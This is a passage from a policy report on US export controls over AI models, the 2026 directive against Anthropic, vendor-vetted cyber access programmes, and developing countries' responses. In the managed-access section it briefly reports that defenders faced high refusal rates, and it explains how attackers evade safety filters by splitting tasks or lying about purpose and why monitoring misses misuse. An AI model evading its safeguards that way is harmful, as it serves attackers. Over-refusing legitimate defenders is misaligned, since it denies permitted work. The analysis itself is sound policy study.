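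Treating the model as software would avoid that difficulty but create another. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, so if a model is only a compiled program, it is hard to see how the letter could apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers in California. A court would probably still accept that closed weights are an item of some kind.

The government's claim about access is much weaker. When someone in Lagos asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer reaches Nigeria. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out, and companies across the industry relied on them. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale notes Congress described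 as an expansion of BIS's authority. That description suggests BIS did not already have the power.

The best reply is that a model's answer can itself be an export. If a model writes working attack code for someone in another country, dangerous information has crossed the border, and it does not much matter whether a person or a machine wrote it. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading of the letter along these lines, in which officials were trying to control what the models could produce for attackers. But this argument justifies a licence only for dangerous output such as attack code, and the letter also covered harmless uses such as help with a school timetable.

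BIS claims that its 2023 chip rule already restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, though this is disputed. Even if BIS is right, the rule applies only after someone ships a chip to a data centre, so it would not apply when a foreigner uses a model in Virginia and nothing is shipped.

One of the two legal provisions the letter cited, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but says that using this provision against every foreign person has no precedent. The government could reasonably answer that spies can open an account from any country, and BIS used a similar argument for its worldwide chip rule in 2025. But that argument would turn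 a provision about particular countries into one with no geographical limit.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Act expressly allows the government to impose such a control by informing a person that a licence is required, which supports the government's case. However, the same section requires public notice and comment in identifying these technologies, and nothing about the Anthropic directive appeared in the Federal Register.

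On balance, the critics have the better argument about ordinary use from abroad. The letter would have been much easier to defend if it had covered only copies of the models and known users with links to hostile intelligence services.

The courts may never rule on whether the directive was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. But Lutnick lifted the directive soon afterwards, which left little for a judge to block. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way. That is sensible advice for a developer, but negotiation leaves customers with no ruling on whether the next order would be legal.

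Mayer Brown warns that BIS could apply the same reasoning to any company selling AI cloud products, particularly one whose tools find security flaws. On a broad reading, companies might also need licences for foreign staff who maintain their AI systems.

### Acting fast without published criteria

The government had a serious reason to hurry. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test, published in July 2026, in which AI models attacked a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which makes the results more relevant here because officials feared that users could bypass those safeguards. A normal rule with a comment period would have taken months, and anyone who knew how to bypass the safeguards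 could have done so in the meantime.

The letter may not have reduced the danger by much. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that officials overstated the additional risk and that the ban was irrelevant to the real problem, since much commercial software already has exploitable flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, but they take the longer-term threat seriously because AI makes sophisticated attacks much cheaper to attempt.

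Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. A method for getting around a model's safeguards works as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad, and most foreigners who lost access had no interest in hacking anyone. Some may have been using the models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The lack of published criteria is harder to defend than the speed. The government could have sent an urgent letter on 12 June and explained its standard a week or two later. Other developers would have wanted to know how capable a model must be to need a licence and how reliable its safeguards must be, and foreign customers what could restore the service. The executive order envisaged tests to identify "covered frontier models", but officials had not released the definitions or procedures by late June.

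Without a public standard, a private letter to one company can influence all the others. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners, which it described as a short-term step. OpenAI could tell from the letter sent to another company what could happen if it refused.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to rule out bad motives. In February 2026 a presidential directive ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March a court blocked parts of the government's action against the company. That dispute may be unrelated to the June letter, but published criteria would have made suspicion of a link much easier to dismiss.

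The administration had already used this method on chip companies. In April 2025 a private letter required Nvidia to get licences for selling its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record was Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator, according to the National Law Review's July article, and no public document recorded the reversal that summer. The June letter cut off users in every country at once, whereas a lost chip sale mostly hurts the seller and one buyer. Chatham House calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance.

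Mayer Brown proposes a reasonable alternative. The regulations have a holding category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it has settled on a permanent classification. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would face the same test. This would not settle the dispute over remote access, and a published threshold might encourage developers to stop just below it. But a hospital abroad could at least find out whether a model it planned to buy was likely to need a licence.

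### What authority remains after 4E091

With 4E091 gone, the Commerce Control List has no entry designed for model weights. Developers can apparently send closed weights to most countries without a licence, as they can most unlisted items, though embargoes and controls on users and purposes still apply. The rule for weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology no longer covers anything, because it depended on 4E091. BIS has kept the worldwide scope of the separate rule on foreign-made chips.

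One restriction on model weights remains in the chip rules for China. Licences for Chinese cloud companies to obtain H200-class chips require a promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips.

The powers behind the June letter never depended on 4E091, so the Commerce Secretary could send a similar letter to any developer today. The same legal doubts would apply, but a model can be switched off faster than a court can decide a case, as Anthropic's customers found. The written rules seem to let an American company send a complete closed model to a Kenyan partner without a licence, yet the government claims the power to stop that partner from using it.

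The November 2026 rule gave BIS another way to act by letter. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for particular items because the risk is too great that they will end up in a data centre serving restricted companies. This power covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them and related software and technology, but it does not settle whether BIS can require a licence for putting ordinary questions to a model.

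In July the National Law Review speculated that BIS's replacement for the 2025 rule might regulate models and access to them. The replacement BIS issued in November covered chip exports, chip manufacturing and rented computing power, but added no new control on models. No second letter like the one to Anthropic appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because these letters are private and people noticed the June one largely because the models stopped working. If officials quietly required a licence before a company could launch its next model in a few countries, customers there might see only a delayed release.

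## Managed access through vetted users and trusted partners

Under managed access, a supplier keeps a model's weights and chooses who can use it, normally without needing a government's approval. The supplier can later withdraw access, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. Under export licensing, a government approves or refuses a particular transfer, after which the goods may leave the seller's control permanently. The two systems can overlap, because a government can make vetting a condition of a licence or insist on approving the customers. The US government did the latter in June 2026, when it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners.

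Managed access owes much to the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, who called it "structured access" in a 2022 paper. Researchers had mostly been arguing about whether to publish models. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy. The developer then has to restrict what users do with the tool and stop them from modifying it to escape the restrictions. Both are easier when the model runs in the cloud. OpenAI had already been offering GPT-3 this way, through an API, since 2020.

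### How suppliers vet and watch their users

A supplier starts by checking who the user is. A passport and a live photograph can identify a person, and a company register can confirm that a firm exists. These checks keep out anonymous users and people the supplier has already banned, but not a spy who works for an honest company or a thief who steals an approved user's login.

Ownership is harder to check, because a registration number does not show who controls a firm. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the June directive followed the discovery that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company US officials believed had ties to China. If the report is right, a customer can pass the supplier's vetting and still alarm the government.

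Suppliers sort a model's abilities into tiers and give the fewest people access to the riskiest ones. This limits how many users could do serious damage, but it cannot neatly separate offensive from defensive uses. A defender who finds a software flaw often has to write code that exploits it to see whether the flaw matters.

Filters are separate programs that block requests or answers that look dangerous. They stop careless and unskilled attackers, but a skilled attacker can break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces or lie about its purpose, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. Filters also block some honest users' requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

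Monitoring can catch some of what the filters miss, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose approved users send a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and the monitoring software flags 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A person has to read the flagged conversations to sort them, and by then the attack may be over. The supplier also can't see what a user does with an answer after copying it elsewhere.

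Suspending an account takes minutes and stops all further requests, but it cannot recover attack code that the customer has already saved. It will sometimes cut off an honest customer, since most alarms are false. An appeal can correct that mistake if the customer is told the reason and someone other than the original reviewer looks at the case.

### The cyber programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving defenders its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received the model, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its use.

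On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. By then, the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic has since widened access. In August it let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5, and it began working with security companies to build the model into their products. Those products give customers results, such as a suggested patch, but don't let them give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that restricting customers in this way is much safer, because the riskiest behaviour happens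 when a user can steer the model directly.

Since October vetted defenders have also been able to use Mythos models directly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
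| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers above ordinary use: Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised test attacks. The company delayed its GPT-6 Astra model in August after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, and it still restricts the model's cyber functions. According to OpenAI's help pages, Blue members get Astra with the same standard safeguards as ordinary users, and get fewer refusals only on some other models. Red members get fewer refusals on Astra too, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber model, but they need another approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

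Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Organisations may have to describe their security skills and planned work. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Members are not allowed to pass access on to customers, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security companies that want to build its models into their services.

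### Who gets in and who decides

Neither company's programme terms or announcements break down participants by country. The best public evidence is a Financial Times report on the June expansion of Glasswing, relayed in Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. It named 14 newly included countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one that is not a high-income country. Adding the United States and the United Kingdom brings the total to 16, which fits Anthropic's "more than 15", so the list may be nearly complete. However, Anthropic said that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to other countries, and that it intended to expand much further.

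The US government is most involved in decisions about access to the most dangerous models. In June it approved the organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5, more than 100 of them according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic now reviews every Specialized application in collaboration with the US government, but does not say who makes the final decision. It mentions no government review for the two lower tiers, and OpenAI describes only its own review for Daybreak. The applicant's own government has no formal role in either programme.

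Public bodies outside the United States can apply to Anthropic for access, but American ones have an extra route. Anthropic announced on 30 November, in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), that verified American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for US government work.

Access has also been withdrawn unequally. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept the preview version of Mythos after the June directive. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access less than three weeks after it was reportedly admitted to Glasswing.

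### An emergency team applies

A low-income African country might have a national computer emergency response team of nine people in its communications ministry. Such teams collect reports of attacks, warn organisations at risk and help them recover. This one might want a Mythos model to find flaws in the government payroll system, analyse malware from hospitals and test the power company's network.

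Anthropic's Defense tier covers the malware analysis, and the team could probably qualify. The team needs a paid account and must provide its legal name, address and business registration number, along with photo identification for whoever applies. A government office may not have a registration number, so it might have to resolve that with Anthropic first. Staff must log in with more than a password, and from 15 December the login method must also resist phishing. This is not very expensive for nine people, but one of them has to know how to set it up.

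The bigger difficulty is that the team mostly protects other people's systems. Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Helping a hospital would probably count as external use, which needs a separate approval for each service. The team's staff would have to run the model themselves and give the hospital only a finished report or patch. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week, which is reasonable for planned work but too long for a team that learns of the rule during an attack. OpenAI lets Daybreak members work on systems they have explicit permission to test, which sounds more suitable, but it also forbids use for customers. It is unclear which rule would apply to a national team.

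The team would need at least the Red Team tier to run test attacks on the power company, and its application would probably fail. It would have to name its lead tester and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It would also need staff with certificates in offensive security, public evidence of their work or a redacted report from an earlier test. The security conditions include background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network connections. A team that works on personal laptops and has never run a formal test could not meet these requirements, even if its staff were trustworthy. To test the grid's most sensitive equipment, the team might need the Specialized tier, where the US government would join the review.

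A team's country could also count against its application. An October version of the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed possible reasons for refusal, including the local legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel the user to hand over access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some national teams are part of intelligence agencies, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is. Anthropic had removed the list of reasons from the page by early December, without making clear whether it still applies the same tests.

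Cost is another obstacle. In April Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million it wrote. If the payroll system has a million lines of code, at roughly ten tokens a line, reading all of it 20 times to look for flaws takes 200 million tokens and costs $5,000. Writing 20 million tokens of notes and patches adds $2,500. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations and nonprofits to apply for subsidies, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee them money or access.

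Published criteria, an appeal and notice before withdrawal would each help the team at a different stage. From published criteria, the team could learn before applying which legal conditions count against its country and what might offset them. A written ban on sharing results with the police might be enough. If Anthropic refuses the team today, the team can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, but Anthropic describes no appeal and does not promise to give reasons, so the team would have to guess what to strengthen. A new reviewer, written reasons and a deadline would make a second attempt much more useful.

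Once the team relies on the model, it needs notice before losing access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A fairer contract might allow immediate suspension for suspected misuse, with an appeal afterwards, but require 30 days' notice for any other withdrawal. The team could use that time to finish its scan, save its records and move to another model. But a promise of notice from Anthropic would not have helped in June, when the company itself had only 90 minutes. The US government would have to make that promise, which is one reason some people want a treaty to guarantee access.

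Appeals would take up the time of reviewers who already can't keep up with Red Team applications. Attackers could also tailor their applications to published criteria, but Anthropic already publicly lists most of the evidence it wants from applicants, so publishing the remaining criteria would probably not help attackers much.

### Does managed access deliver most of the benefit?

Supporters can argue that managed access gives recipient countries most of the benefit of a powerful model at less risk. The claim about risk is convincing when the alternative is open release, but managed access is riskier than refusing everyone because a thief could steal an approved account. Much of the evidence that the safeguards work comes from the companies that sell the models.

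Recipients benefit most when the flaw is in widely used software. If a Glasswing partner fixes an operating system, a clinic in Malawi can get the repair in an ordinary update without applying to anyone. This is a good reason to start with the biggest software makers, but their patches don't fix a tax website that a local contractor wrote ten years ago, and they only protect people who install them. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that financial cybersecurity rules in developing economies are often inadequate, and predicts that models like Mythos will put these countries further behind.

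Late access is also less useful to defenders. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Its verification programme opened Mythos models to a wider group of defenders in October, six months after the first Glasswing partners got access. A country that gets access next spring may face attackers who already have similar models.

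The June shutdown made **dependence** the hardest objection to dismiss. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) warns that siding with one superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The risk depends on how the model is used. A one-off search for flaws carries fairly little risk, because a patch keeps working after the supplier withdraws the model that wrote it. But a hospital network that relies on the model to respond to attacks every night could be in serious trouble if it lost access.

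**Surveillance** is harder to avoid, because monitoring helps make the access safe. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it keep their data. A national team's records could amount to a list of unrepaired weaknesses in government systems, held by a foreign company that must obey American courts. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption in the programme, at least for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. That would be a sensible compromise if a small public team could qualify, but the exemptions are more likely to go to large customers with lawyers and bargaining power.

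**Unequal vetting** is the easiest objection to remedy. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) objects that access and early warning depend on companies and on security coalitions that many countries never joined. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it prioritized the software with the most users. But Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack that disabled every computer in the country would still affect fewer people than the 100 million Anthropic estimated for most Glasswing partners.

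The Red Team rules have a smaller flaw of the same kind. A private testing firm can prove its credentials with full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, but Anthropic does not list membership as proof for a government team. Many national emergency teams, including some in poorer countries, already belong to FIRST, and Anthropic could easily accept their membership as proof.

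## How developing countries respond

Recipient countries have little influence over US export rules, but they can choose how to respond. Some accept the supplier's conditions, or police their own data centres to keep receiving chips. Others buy from several suppliers, build part of the technology at home or contest the rules in international bodies. Most countries combine these responses, and would have chosen some of them even without US restrictions.

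| Response | Main cases | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the supplier's conditions | UAE, Saudi Arabia (both rich) | US chip licensing |
| Police diversion at home | Singapore (rich), Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | US controls, in force or expected, and a smuggling scandal |
| Buy from several suppliers | Brazil, India | Mostly price and foreign policy |
| Build partial national capacity | India, Kenya, Brazil | Mostly older plans for industry and public services |
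| Contest the rules | BRICS, UN General Assembly | Wider worries about unequal access |

The three rich states have money, experienced officials and close ties to Washington, so their results are a poor guide to what Kenya or Malawi could obtain.

### Accepting the supplier's conditions

A government may accept a supplier's conditions because it can't get the product elsewhere and refusing would only mean a longer wait. The best-documented deals are in the Gulf. In 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the UAE accepted American security and compliance terms, which included removing Huawei equipment. It also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects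 over ten years.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN, which plans to spend more than $100 billion, has also aligned itself with American technology rules.

The UAE's bargain seems to have worked so far, since American officials now approve most chip shipments there by default. But few countries could copy it, because the promised investment averages $140 billion a year, roughly Kenya's annual output. A poor country could more easily offer the security terms, although replacing Huawei equipment is expensive for countries whose phone networks run on it.

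The US government has considered making such terms standard. Under a draft rule that leaked in March 2026, a single buyer seeking more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from its government and a matching investment in American AI. Officials withdrew the draft within days. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official quoted by Fudan University, worried that the government wanted the licences for leverage over allies rather than for security. If he is right, a country could meet every reasonable security demand and still have to invest in American AI to get the chips.

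The **American AI Exports Program** targets a wider range of buyers. It grew out of a July 2025 executive order that promotes the use of American AI technology abroad. On 16 March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies, led by American industry, to propose export packages in the 90 days from 1 April. A full package contains chips and servers, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors. Some groups must offer the full package and be ready to sell it continuously, while others can form around a single deal and supply only what it needs. The Commerce Secretary leads the selection, in consultation with other departments.

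A health ministry with few engineers could find an American package attractive because it would sign one contract instead of six. The 2025 order also directs federal agencies to support chosen packages with loans and guarantees, which probably matters more in Ghana than in Abu Dhabi. But a country that buys everything from one American group has no second supplier if the US government changes its mind, as it did about Fable 5. The packages must also comply with export controls, so a Brazilian buyer could still need a licence for the chips.

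Fudan University argues that the United States is turning chips into something it can trade for political alignment. A Chinese university has reasons to describe American policy that way, but the terms for the UAE fit the description. It is too early to tell whether the programme would offer poor countries less demanding terms.

### Policing diversion to keep access

A country can also try to reassure the supplier by catching smugglers itself. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS considers a country's own controls and cooperation when it decides licence applications for the five listed countries.

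Malaysia had the most to lose. Data centre and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Since July 2025 it had required permits for American AI chips leaving the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* explains that importing the chips did not require a licence, and data centres did not have to disclose their customers. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity served the Chinese market.

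On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he wanted to be sure restricted chips were for domestic use. The plan was probably a response to export controls, although it came four days before BIS announced its rule. Malaysian officials already expected new restrictions, and American investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a Malaysian unit, had helped divert Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies.

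The disclosures would help somewhat. A data centre running 10,000 H100s at full load needs more than ten megawatts, so an operator that imported that many but drew only two megawatts would need to explain the difference. But regulators cannot work out the exact number of chips from electricity use, let alone who is renting them.

After the American announcement, Johari told data centres to comply and narrowed the planned duty to declare GPUs. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that operators will have to declare only those covered by US export controls. His ministry did not yet know who the data centres' Chinese customers were. Most operators had signed confidentiality agreements, and those that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the machines. The government expects to bring the data-centre bill to parliament in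 2027, so the law may come too late to help operators that already serve large Chinese customers, which need American licences by 17 February.

Malaysia acted faster against named companies. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, the trade ministry had data centres told not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. The next day Malaysia's second finance minister told Bloomberg, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

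The cost to Malaysia's economy looks manageable. In its worst case, CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. That case assumes six months of disruption at data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. Local data-centre owners would bear more of the cost than these figures suggest. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards American companies, which don't need the five-country licence. That shift would protect Malaysian builders, who mostly work for those companies, but only if the companies keep building in Malaysia. The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres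 overseas.

Singapore, which is rich, had far less policing left to do. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that the government tracked how its data centres used advanced chips and could help American officials make checks. He added that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there. The American and Singaporean governments agreed the same day to work on continued "trusted access" for users in Singapore.

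Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import high-end chips and to act against those that re-export them. She also said Thailand would have to talk to Washington about maintaining supplies, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Separately, the Thai cabinet approved a framework for data centres in early November. It sorts them into seven classes by electricity use and would put the larger ones in industrial zones. The government was only starting to allocate power to data centres, so operators still had time to change their mix of customers, an industry representative told UDN's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局*, a Taiwanese report.

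Indonesia first stressed that it was non-aligned and also a friend of the United States, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). On 27 November its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government would agree a common position among its ministries, strengthen governance of data centres and talk to American officials about licences. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that she urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for.

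That request may be difficult to enforce. A researcher quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* said that Indonesia has no dedicated export control regime and relies on scattered customs and trade laws, while Thailand has not fully implemented its own framework. Indonesia still cooperates on individual cases. Its police confirmed that the FBI had asked them to investigate suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed, but denied a report that they had already searched the company's office.

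Brazil has announced a review instead of new policing, and two ministers now lead a task force to measure the rule's effects. The government pointed out that the rule requires authorisation and is not a ban. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) notes that the US government does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips to China. ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, complains that local companies must apply for licences while American competitors in the same market do not have to.

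So far there is little sign that enforcing export controls keeps a country off the American list. Singapore has export control laws, launched an investigation in February 2025 and worked with American officials on an inspection at Megaspeed that June. BIS still put it on the same list as Indonesia. Then, on 26 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was not letting server makers deliver orders to customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. It was unclear whether the pause was temporary. A company worried about breaking the law can stop supplying countries regardless of how well they enforce controls, much as Anthropic switched off its models for everyone in June.

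Policing may do more good once BIS starts deciding applications, because a company in a country with reliable records should find it easier to prove where its chips are. It is also useful domestically, since Malaysia can hardly plan its electricity supply without knowing what its data centres contain.

### Buying from several suppliers

A second supplier limits the damage when the first cuts a country off, and competition can lower prices. But a second contract is not enough by itself, because the government also has to be able to move its data, software and daily work to the alternative. Political scientist Zenobia Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that dependence becomes dangerous when a country can't replace a supplier quickly and affordably.

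Suppose Kenya's tax authority uses an American model to answer taxpayers' questions and pays for a Chinese one as a backup. If nobody has tested the backup on Kenyan tax law or in Swahili, it could give wrong answers when the authority needs it. To keep the backup ready, the authority has to run the same tests on both systems, train staff to use both and store records in a form that both can read. A small agency may reasonably decide that it can afford this only for essential services.

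Having a Chinese supplier can help protect a country against American restrictions, but it may also have helped bring one about in Brazil. American cloud companies operate there alongside Huawei's cloud business, and developers are building a data-centre complex linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. This mix probably owes more to commercial decisions than to any plan for escaping American controls. But according to Exame, the US government cited Huawei's cloud operations and the rapid growth of Brazilian data centres as reasons for putting Brazil on its list.

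Southeast Asian governments have welcomed data-centre investment from both the United States and China. A researcher quoted by CNA thinks this makes them look to each power like a friend of its rival. The UAE got better access to American chips partly by giving up Chinese equipment. A country that wants the best terms from one superpower may have to give up suppliers from the other, and lose the bargaining power that comes from having both options.

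India has spread its dependence more widely. Indian organisations have reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and the UAE is financing a supercomputer for the country. India also supports its own language models. American companies and Gulf investors both want to enter its large market, which gives India more bargaining power than most developing countries have.

Several suppliers can also be subject to the same export rule. Woodward and Rogoyski report that India's programmes still depend on foreign chips, so the same American licence rule could affect both a model from Bengaluru and a cloud contract with a French company. In Malaysia, an analyst quoted by The Business Times expects cloud providers to consider more than one chip vendor. Using a second vendor would help if Nvidia had production problems, but switching to AMD would not avoid American law.

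### Building partial national capacity

Sovereign AI means national control over some part of AI supply, such as the computers, the data or the models. Governments often announce it as a single goal, but running an existing model domestically costs far less than training a new frontier model. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, for example on a local language, falls between the two in cost. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for each.

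| Goal | Order of cost | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-weight model for national languages | Under $10 million a model | The original developer, for better versions |
| Run models at home for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Foreign chips and maintenance |
| Test models and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled staff who stay |
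| Train one frontier model in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Foreign chips, large amounts of power and scarce researchers |
| Train one frontier model in late 2027 (projected) | $1 billion to $3 billion | The same |

The training figures leave out most of what a new developer would need. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws about as much electricity as a small city.

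Running a large model domestically also takes substantial hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, a ministry would need at least five servers to load the model, and many more to serve a whole country. A smaller model would be enough for many public services and could run on a single server.

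Matching older models also gets cheaper quickly. Better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of about 23 over three years. Training that cost $50 million in 2023 would cost about $2.2 million in 2026, even without cheaper chips. Meanwhile, the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, or about 43 over three years. A determined middle-income country can therefore afford a model that was impressive a few years ago, but it will keep falling behind the leaders.

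A slightly old model is good enough for some jobs, such as sorting medical records or looking for suspicious entries in a computer log. It is less useful against attackers who have the newest models, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski treat national capacity as a minimum to fall back on. They recommend that governments keep copies of lawfully obtained weights, because American or Chinese officials could restrict future releases. Storing the weights costs little, but they are only useful if the country also has machines that can run them.

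Foreign companies are closely involved in most national programmes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's finding that about 70% of the projects in its index have at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of these partners are American. CNAS concludes that a country building data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly swaps one form of dependence on the United States for another. The UAE and Japan, both rich, account for over two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, so global totals are of very little use for understanding poor countries.

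India has put more effort into using AI than into matching the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the Carnegie Endowment's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, published in June 2026, to describe government support for models such as Sarvam, which are trained on Indian languages and used in health and education services. The Carnegie report and a Tony Blair Institute study support their broader conclusion that the stronger national programmes manage dependence without ending it. These programmes give a country a fallback and control over its data and how it uses AI. That seems a realistic aim, provided officials don't present it to voters as independence.

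Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus run with foreign partners. The campus could bring jobs, tax revenue and faster local service, but the government would have only limited control over foreign-owned machines, even if they are in Kenya. It could ask for more in return for land and power, such as a guaranteed share of the computing for universities and public agencies. Even a $50 million computing centre is a hard choice for a government that still has schools to connect to the grid, so several African governments might do better to share one.

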